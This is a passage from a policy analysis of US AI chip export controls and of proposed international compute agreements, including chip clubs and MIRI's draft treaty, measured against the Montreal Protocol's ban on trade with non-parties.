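| Middle group (most of the world) | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country until the end of 2027, with ways to get more |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Presumption of denial |

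Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. BIS set the limit in computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips as they improved. CSIS calculated that the limit equaled about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, a model due later in 2025. A country could double its limit through an agreement with Washington. A company in the middle group that met strict security standards and cut its supply-chain ties with China could get up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

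For the middle group, the rule was somewhat like a treaty that rewards its members. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives BIS's stated aim as access for "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". But Carnegie notes that the rule did not mention any way for a country to move into the favoured group, and CSIS interprets its purpose as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the leaders. India could therefore earn access to more chips but not equal standing, while China could earn neither.

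Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months.

### Licensed sales of the H200

Meanwhile the administration opened a narrow legal route to China. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more capable relative of the H100 but by then well behind Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, it replaced the presumption of denial with a review of each application. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

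- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned companies can't use the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export

The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World as *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

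The main obstacle then turned out to be the Chinese government. In July 2026 the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the government had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, the H100 price that CSIS's figures imply, that is roughly 100,000 chips, a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

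Chinese companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips, but their government rejected most of them because it wanted to depend less on American technology. A trade ban works by withholding something the excluded state wants, and China had already decided to do without most of these chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent American computing power. BIS had barred them from buying the best chips through third countries, but had not clearly barred them from paying a foreign data centre to run their programs. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

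This was leakage, though in an unusual direction. The restricted activity, Chinese AI development, moved to countries that were allowed to buy the chips.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. It requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, far below the roughly 25,000 older chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022. The rule also applies to chips already sold. If a data centre in Norway starts renting to a Chinese company next year, its owner may need an American licence for machines it has already installed. A data centre already above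 the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face future export restrictions. Rental for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, is exempt.

The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. BIS considers these countries likely to let chips through to China. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

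The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it power over such sales. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

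Nobody knows exactly how much compute the rule will cut off. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of that would come from other buyers in the newly restricted countries, but even a third of the total would exceed a year of licensed H200 sales at last quarter's rate. Renting was therefore probably a much bigger source of compute for China than legal purchases. Kress expected no effect on Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

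### Bills in Congress

Congress may tighten the controls again. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for over half a century. The bills are not yet law, but according to Eastland they would limit Nvidia's and ASML's business in China.

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, as Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains of the version first introduced. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which a president can veto, so it would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted.
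- The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that their chips stay where they are allowed to be.
- The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips.

China's government had already condemned the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rule, it promised countermeasures but did not name any.

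### Pax Silica

The United States has also organised its partners through Pax Silica, a group of countries it launched in December 2025 to cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. India signed up in February 2026, and the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade report. On 15 November ten members, including Israel and Qatar, signed a declaration that protecting these supply chains is a "shared endeavor". The text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

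Pax Silica has members and non-members, but it isn't a non-party ban. Its declaration commits members to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own export rules. Members plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience, and none has the job of limiting anyone's AI development.

Membership does not exempt a country from American controls either. BIS announced its new rule on the day of the signing. Two signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, now need licences for advanced chips, with exceptions for certain buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that the rule's easier category is closed to companies based in Israel, so Israeli chip designers without prior approval face disruption too.

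### How the controls differ from a non-party ban

| | Montreal Protocol's non-party ban | US chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any state that has not joined | China, Macau and 21 other places under US arms embargoes, with their companies abroad; lighter rules for some others |
| What triggers exclusion | Staying outside the controls | Being on the list, or having a parent company there |
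| What ends it | Joining, or proving compliance | A change in American policy |
| Who decides | The parties together | The US government, with allies deciding on their own machines |

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American list includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are listed because of arms embargoes and have almost no AI industry. The list was not drawn up with AI in mind, and how a country uses chips does not affect whether it is listed. A Chinese company that trained only small models under close inspection would face the same limits as one that built weapons, apart from exceptions like the one for recommendation systems.

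Conduct matters more for countries in between. BIS restricted the five new countries because they might pass chips on, and it can restrict more. A government such as Malaysia's could plausibly get the licence requirement lifted by stopping smuggling. But BIS has not said what would be enough, whereas the Montreal Protocol lets a non-party trade once its data show that it meets the treaty's limits.

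Under the H200 licensing rules, a Chinese company that satisfies BIS about security is still subject to a cap, because China may receive only half as many chips as American customers. BIS says its conditions are meant to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, so a buyer cannot remove the cap through compliance.

In practice, changes to the controls have come from bargaining. The H200 sales followed a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. This was part of a truce in which China also suspended some of its controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronics. A state that can't meet conditions has a strong reason to seek leverage instead. China processes about 90%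 of the world's rare earths, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for the chip controls.

China has no say in any of these decisions, and America's allies have little. Within the United States, it isn't always clear who is in charge. The Commerce Department normally issues export rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. A foreign government that wanted to negotiate its way out of the controls would have trouble knowing whose promise to rely on.

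### Why defenders want no way out

Defenders of the controls say that comparing them with the Montreal Protocol misunderstands their purpose. A country that joined the ozone treaty and cut its CFCs was no longer a problem for the others, but the United States fears what China's military could do with advanced AI. BIS justified even the H200 licences by the need to maintain "technological superiority". China can't join a group whose purpose is to stay ahead of it, so the controls deliberately give China no way to end its exclusion.

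Offering China a way out of the controls would also require trust that doesn't exist. If China promised to limit its training runs in return for chips, the United States would have to check what those chips were computing, and it would have trouble getting them back if China broke the promise. The stakes were lower under the ozone treaty, where a country that cheated gained some cheap foam. On this view, withholding the chips is safer because it works whether or not China is honest.

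The controls have had some success in achieving their aim. The London think tank Chatham House criticizes the policy in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) but accepts that it has limited the computing resources of Chinese companies. The rush to rent chips in Malaysia also suggests that the controls have had an effect, because companies that could easily buy good chips at home would have had less need to go abroad.

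Washington's decision to license H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies is hard to reconcile with the defenders' argument that the controls are meant to keep advanced chips from a military rival. One explanation is that a limited supply of older chips keeps China behind while earning money for American firms. Many in Congress don't accept this, which is why the three bills have got so far.

### The critics' case

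Chatham House argues that the policy wrongly treats chips as a permanent bottleneck. Growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce, and smugglers have allegedly used third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for China. Developers are also getting more from each chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. The benefits of AI also increasingly depend on how widely people use it, and smaller models on ordinary hardware can support wide use.

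The efficiency argument is the strongest, but it shows less than Chatham House suggests. A company that gets more from each chip would get even more from having more chips, and American companies can copy the techniques. At the rate of improvement that CNAS cites, a Chinese company with an eighth of an American rival's compute could match that rival's model about two years later, by which time the rival would have a better one. So the controls can keep China behind for as long as they limit its compute, but they can't keep it below any fixed level of ability for long. That is enough for someone concerned with relative military power, but not for someone who worries that any country might build a particular dangerous system.

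Chatham House also criticises the swing in US policy from the Diffusion Rule to the H200 licences while Congress pushed in the opposite direction. Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies that plan years ahead can't know which rules will apply. Chatham House recommends adding limits on who can use powerful models and on cloud access, with allies agreeing on shared rules. Seven months later the November rule covered cloud access, but the United States wrote it alone.

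CSIS raised a different objection in early 2025, about countries other than China. It thought the Diffusion Rule would make middle-group states resentful by implying they were not allowed to catch up. Some might work together to build their own AI industry, or turn to the free models that China publishes. These countries had been more willing to go along with controls aimed only at China. Under the November rule, several of them again need US permission, and the rule lists no steps that would end this requirement.

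### China's own chips

How long exclusion can hurt China depends largely on how soon it can replace what it can't buy. In early 2025, CSIS put Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, at least one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so Huawei was roughly two to four years behind. CSIS's conversion of the Diffusion Rule's limits gives an idea of how much difference a generation makes, since one GB300 does the work of almost four H100s, which are one generation older.

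Output is a bigger constraint than quality, because a company can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them and using more electricity. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Private analysts published higher estimates, and Kessler had an interest in a low figure because it made the controls look effective. By his estimate, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 equalled three years of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate. China has surely expanded production since these estimates were made, but by how much is uncertain.

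Beijing's refusal of the H200s is weak evidence that Huawei's chips are now good enough. Chinese companies still wanted the H200s, and several large internet firms took about 10,000 each. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so Beijing may have judged that old American chips were not worth the damage to Huawei's sales. Refusing Rubins would show much more confidence in Huawei's chips.

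How long the gap lasts will probably depend on chip-making machines. Huawei's chips come from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which has to print fine patterns by repeating steps on older lithography machines. This makes more chips faulty and raises the cost of each good one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will need foreign chips for several more years, and the offer of access to them will be worth less to Beijing each year after that.

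## Proposals for a chip club that begins with the United States and its allies

American chip controls set no conditions that China could meet to end them. Some researchers want the United States and its allies to use their hold on the chip supply differently, selling to any state that accepts common rules on AI and refusing the rest. In an online comment, Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team in Arcadia Impact's AI Safety Governance Taskforce, cited the Montreal Protocol's trade measures against non-signatories and suggested that AI treaties should make staying out costly in a similar way, for example through conditions on market access. She does not say what trade the members would cut off or how they would police the ban. Three longer proposals give those details, though they borrow mainly from aviation and nuclear power.

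### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. A state would pass if its laws met common standards and its regulators could enforce them. Under the proposed standards, governments would license large data centres and any model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many.

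Certified states would stop importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They could also stop exporting chips to them.

The model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It can't punish anyone, but American regulators can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the European Union have similar rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the biggest markets therefore has to meet the standards.

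The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that neglect those rules, works in much the same way. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That is encouraging, although they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. Iran and North Korea are still on its blacklist, much as the states most attached to chemical weapons stayed out of the treaty banning them.

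The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect military limits to take much longer to negotiate. The exemption makes it easier for states to join, but a certified China or United States could keep building the systems the other fears most.

### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, the organisation should certify only states that have written the trade bans into their own law. They argue that this reverses the usual problem of enforcing a treaty, in which each member has to make an effort to punish an outsider and would prefer the others to do it. Under their proposal, the ban would already be law in every certified state, so a government that wanted an exception would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate.

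The ten-state example shows why this could work. Suppose nine states are members and one is not. A member that reopens trade with the outsider gains 1, but if it loses its certificate, it loses trade worth 8 with the other eight members. A member gains from the exception only if all nine make it together. Barrett and Dannenberg assumed that no member could make an exception alone, and the certification rule would be a way to make that assumption hold.

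The rule works only if the organisation actually withdraws certificates. When South Korea broke the ozone treaty's non-party ban in 2008 and 2009, the other parties noted the breach and took no further action. Members would be even more reluctant to decertify a country with a large market, because they would all lose its trade. Trager and colleagues also expect the strict rule to need more political will at the start. They warn that if one key state left, others might follow until the ban became voluntary or the scheme collapsed.

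### Proving which AI went into a product

The import ban would be hard to enforce because no laboratory test could distinguish a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model from any other car. The same problem of detection led the ozone parties to give up in 1993 on restricting goods made with CFCs.

The closest answer in Trager and colleagues' work is chain-of-custody auditing, which the Forest Stewardship Council uses for timber. The Council certifies forests and the companies that handle the wood. Inspectors check records instead of products, so a shop can sell a table as sustainable without testing it. Under a similar system for AI, a car maker would have to document which models its designers and suppliers used and where developers had trained them.

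This would probably work less well for AI than for wood. A sawmill can't honestly sell more certified planks than it could cut from the certified logs it bought, so auditors can compare the two quantities. But a model isn't used up, and a company that pays for a certified one can secretly use an uncertified one too. Some Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and a factory could run one on its own computers without leaving an invoice for an auditor to find.

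Members could instead judge goods by the country they come from, as an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) proposes for aluminium in a climate treaty. Customs officers would need to know only where a shipment came from. But AI can contribute to almost any product, so members would have to refuse nearly all goods from an uncertified state, not just one product such as aluminium. That threat would be as hard to believe as the blanket climate sanctions that Barrett doubted, especially if the state were China.

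An import ban is most practical for AI services. A paid chatbot has a known developer, so a government can check whether the developer's country holds a certificate and keep the service off the market if it doesn't. The import ban would put pressure on states that hope to sell AI abroad but would do little to states that want AI for their own use. For those states, members would need the ban on chip exports.

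### Trade law

Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would allow both bans. They rely on the exceptions for protecting life and health and on the security exceptions, which let a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security. They think the exceptions arguably cover how a product was made as well as what it is. They also cite an agreement on technical barriers to trade, which favours rules based on international standards, and suggest that the new organisation could set those standards. Lawyers still disagree about whether trade law covers AI.

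If the security exceptions did not cover the bans, the bans might have to pass a necessity test like the one the ozone ban could have faced. Under WTO rulings from 2001 and 2005, judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade, and they ask whether a milder measure was available.

Trager and colleagues are confident that the aim is important, but say that how much a ban would contribute to it, and what the alternatives are, would depend on the design. If customs officers can't tell which goods involved uncertified AI, the import ban contributes little to safety, which also weakens the legal case for it. A chip ban is easier to defend on this point because it directly limits who can train large models.

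The argument from international standards would also be weak for a club of allies. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, WTO judges decided that standards count as international only if the body that sets them is open to all WTO members, which include China.

### Withholding chips

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a club that would use chips as its main source of pressure. Members would promise to regulate AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, to share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to keep non-members from undercutting either promise. Each government would decide its own policy on less dangerous systems. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

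He would extend the controls from chips to cloud computing and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chatham House favours layered controls like these because an adversary would find it much harder to evade all of them at once than to evade one.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, borrows more closely from nuclear treaties in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), parties export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets and inspects. Belfield proposes an AI agency that would set and inspect safeguards for the largest training runs. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would then refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. By an estimate he helped produce,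 such chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the chip trade would continue as before.

Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only a small group, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate production. An outsider that these five refused to supply could not buy comparable chips elsewhere, so the pressure to join would be close to its maximum from the first day. In Barrett's model, by contrast, outsiders can trade with each other, and the pressure builds as membership grows. But the five would also have less reason to offer good terms than the ozone parties, which had to bargain with China and India because their ban did not work well without them.

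To stop smuggling, Belfield would start with a registry of advanced chips, which might need reports from only six companies. Audits would come next, followed by chips with built-in controls. Such a chip could confirm its location by how quickly it answered a signal, or stop working unless it kept receiving a coded approval. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such technology, finds that this proposal and others like it depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. The registry needs no new technology, so a basic ban could begin before the chip controls are ready.

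### Whether China could join

A state joined the Montreal Protocol by ratifying it, without a vote by the other parties. They made a decision only when a state wanted to trade without joining. In all three AI proposals, a state would also need someone else to find that it met the standards before it could trade. This makes sense because chips would be hard to take back from a state that later broke the rules. But China's chances of being allowed to trade would then depend on who made the finding.

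Trager and colleagues treat China as a possible member and expect it to develop a capable AI regulator of its own. They would invite every UN member to help design the scheme, while letting a smaller group begin in parallel. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in their summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that even a few major players might be enough to start. The organisation would decide whether China qualified, but they do not specify how it would vote. The options they mention include consensus, votes weighted by the size of a country's economy, and board seats reserved for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. China would benefit from reserved seats, since its best models trail American ones by only about seven months, according to the estimate used by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit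 Frontier AI*. Under consensus, the United States could block China's certificate.

Trager and colleagues write in a footnote that they expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because the present restrictions seem to depend on other factors too. If so, China could pass every test and sell its AI services to other members, but still face a control on chips that targets it by name.

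O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to keep the three commitments, but he does not decide whether to admit only democracies. Members would set the conditions together, with procedures to restrain the more powerful members, though he proposes no voting rule. He suggests that the scheme might at first resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western allies withheld technology from communist countries during the Cold War. CoCom also embargoed China, which could not have ended the embargo by joining. A club that began this way would have to change its purpose before China could join.

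He concedes that the scheme would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted" if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. The reason to admit China would then be its strength, whatever its record on safety, so China would have good reason to build the industry first and negotiate later. Members have the best chance to trade access for commitments while China still needs their chips, but that is also when they feel least need to admit China.

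Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He also says the Secure Chips Agreement would be less antagonistic than today's controls, since China could get them loosened by proving compliance. These positions are hard to combine, because a state would have to take part in the agency before it could buy the chips, and he expects the agency not to include China.

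If China came into compliance, the participating states could reassess its access, but he does not say what vote that would require. He discusses voting only for a separate joint project to build advanced AI, in which he expects the United States to make the decisions and consult its allies. Taiwan's status would be another obstacle, because the agreement needs Taiwan to participate actively.

China could meet the conditions in Trager and colleagues' scheme and might meet those in O'Keefe's, but it would probably not get the chance to in Belfield's. None of the three schemes guarantees China equal terms, because each lets the founders set the rules for admission and voting, and China would probably not be a founder.

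### What members would pay for

O'Keefe's second commitment, benefit-sharing, resembles the Multilateral Fund because richer members would pay to make joining attractive. But the Fund covers the extra cost of obeying the treaty, and most poor countries would have little such cost under an AI agreement because they have no advanced AI industry to convert. Trager and colleagues would reduce that cost further by having their proposed organisation monitor companies for governments that asked.

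These countries would give up the chance to develop powerful AI later on their own terms. That is much harder to price than the machines and chemicals that the Fund's officials dealt with. A promise to share the benefits of AI also has no natural limit, and the United States was worried about setting that kind of precedent when it opposed an ozone fund in 1990.

O'Keefe's plan would require the states that stood to gain most from advanced AI to pay, chiefly the United States, and probably China if it joined. He does not specify an amount or a formula for dividing the cost, whereas the ozone parties adopted the United Nations scale. He wants the recipients to help design the programme from the beginning, which goes further than the ozone parties did in 1987. But he also presents benefit-sharing as a way to compete with Chinese offers of technology, and a fund with that purpose would need rethinking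 if China became a member.

Belfield would give his agency a similar duty to spread the benefits of AI. He cites French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so €500 million would buy a little over 20,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on more chips than that, though they were older.

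### What a departing state could keep

A country that took the Fund's money, converted its factories and then left the ozone treaty would keep equipment that no longer needed CFCs, so the payments would still have served their purpose. In AI, the benefit may be the very thing the agreement restricts. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept computing power and model weights, then defect and keep both. The forms of benefit-sharing he lists differ a lot in how much a defecting state could keep, and so do the ways of sharing weights.

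| Benefit | What a state could keep after leaving |
|---|---|
| Subsidised use of models that run abroad | Nothing, once members close its accounts |
| Help with adapting models and training staff | The skills |
| Cash | Whatever it bought |
| Computing capacity on its own territory | The chips, unless members could disable them |
| Model weights | A permanent copy |

Subsidised access is therefore the safest benefit to give, but it leaves recipients dependent on the members that run the models. Many governments want their own computing power and would find this benefit the least attractive.

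Belfield thinks members have less to fear from a state that keeps its chips, because new generations arrive so fast that old ones soon can't compete at the frontier. This is right about commercial competition but less reassuring about safety, because the same chips could train more capable models as algorithms improved.

The notice period for leaving matters for the same reason. Finke recommends four months for an agreement signed by NATO members and China, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A short period would let the leading states resume development if an outsider was about to catch up, but it would also give members little time to respond to a state that was leaving with their chips.

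Factories are a bigger worry than chips because they can keep producing for many years. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty text with notes, would give chip sales between parties a presumption of approval, but not sales of chip-making machines. According to the notes, this is because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. If a club adopted that rule, China could buy chips as a member but would still depend on other members to make them. Beijing, which turned away H200s to avoid that kind of dependence, would probably want access to the machines as well.

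## Draft agreements with China as a founding member

In the chip clubs that O'Keefe and Belfield propose, the United States and its allies would write the rules before China could apply to join. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, instead think an agreement can work only if the United States and China lead it together. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which they mean AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

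Two draft agreements include China as a founding member. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and offer the text as an illustration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed in November. It would halt work on more capable AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

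### Limits on training and a register of chips

The November draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

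Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low because nobody can predict from the size of a run what the model will be able to do. Developers could keep using their existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations in a run to train one further.

Better methods would weaken these limits, so the draft would also restrict research, including research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The drafters regret this but think it necessary.

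Governments could check the limits only if they knew where the chips were. Each member would have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Within 120 days, it would give the agreement's technical body a register of these chips, with their locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. An appendix gives a slower and more believable timetable, in which the authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day but take up to two years to find the smallest.

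### Chips for members only

Article VI of the November draft contains a non-party ban. As in the earlier version, sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, but the technical body would normally refuse to let a member sell AI chips or chip-making machines to a non-party. The draft calls this a "presumption of denial", the term American officials used for China in 2022, but under the draft a state could end it by joining.

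The article also covers other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in phones and laptops. Members could sell these to a non-party only with the technical body's authorisation. If the body were strict, non-parties would lose far more trade than under a ban on AI chips alone, but the members' chipmakers would also lose many customers.

The notes from If Anyone Builds It describe access to chips as a "positive incentive to join", meaning that members can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". Under the November draft, only members may own or run AI chips on a scale that could lead to superintelligence. If a state seems to be trying to build superintelligence, any member may respond with sanctions, sabotage, seizure of the chips or, as a last resort, a military strike. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data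 centres under supervision, though the drafters suggest that members could end that too.

The Montreal Protocol was much gentler on non-parties. They lost trade but could still make and use as many CFCs as they liked. Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them, so a government that refused to join the draft AI agreement might reasonably see it as an ultimatum.

The drafters are this severe because they think a single outsider could undo everyone else's restraint. They compare a superintelligence built outside the agreement to a full-scale nuclear war. They also note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. They estimate that a US–Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

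Barrett's ten-state example does not capture this problem. Each state that gave up CFCs did some good on its own, and the Montreal Protocol could work with 24 small states outside it. The drafters believe that if 190 states complied and one built a superintelligence, they would all be no better off than if none had complied. Members who believed this would readily withhold chips from outsiders, but a ban that brought in nearly every state could still fail.

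### What each country would give up

The United States and China would accept the same limits on training, but the limits would cost them different things.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States would give up its lead in AI. They also list as drawbacks the lost benefits of better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspectors would learn secrets. The government might also have to compensate the owners of chips that it moved or restricted. The limits on research could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the government can keep privately produced nuclear research secret.

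China would give up its chance to catch up, and the freeze would extend to hardware. Its chips are at least a generation behind Nvidia's, and the draft would restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. China could buy chip-making machines only if the United States agreed. The draft lets the two governments cap the world's total production of AI chips but does not specify how to divide it. China might not consider these terms equal, because it would have the same obligations as the United States but would probably have fewer and worse chips for as long as the agreement lasted.

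Joining would not necessarily end the American export controls either. Under Article VI, the technical body would have to approve most chip sales between members, but no member would have to sell chips or drop its own controls. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still face such controls. To offer China a real exchange, the United States would have to commit in the text to lifting its chip controls for as long as China complied.

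### Votes between two powers

The two countries would run the November agreement through an Executive Council, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two. With two members, any majority is unanimous, so the council would decide by consensus. Each country could also veto the technical body's decisions. This would give China the same standing as the United States, which none of the proposals for a chip club guarantees.

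The drawback is that neither country could act against the other through the council. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, that treaty's council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. A finding that a member has broken the agreement would also need consensus. Enforcement between the two leading powers would therefore depend on what their intelligence agencies found and what each was willing to do about it.

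A deadlock would leave the existing limits in place, so neither country could loosen them alone. But it could also block tightening that might be needed as methods improved. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

Other members would have little say. The council could invite them to debates, and they could propose amendments, but the council could ignore their proposals. Amendments would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed. This would avoid the years of delay that followed each ozone amendment, but a government that joined would be agreeing in advance to whatever the two later decided. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply machines and memory for AI chips, could probably bargain for seats on the council, since the ban would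 not work without them, but each new seat would add another veto.

The earlier version is closer to the ozone treaty. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, every party has one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. Five seats on a 15-seat council go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, and the conference elects the other ten members. Smaller states would have more reason to accept such a body, but those two countries would probably fear being outvoted on a matter they considered vital to their security.

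The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem with rich and poor countries, and solved it by requiring a majority of each group in votes. A compute agreement could require the consent of both the United States and China, plus a majority of the other members.

### Taiwan's part

The two founders would not make most of the chips they sought to control. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not be a party, for the same reason it could not join the ozone treaty.

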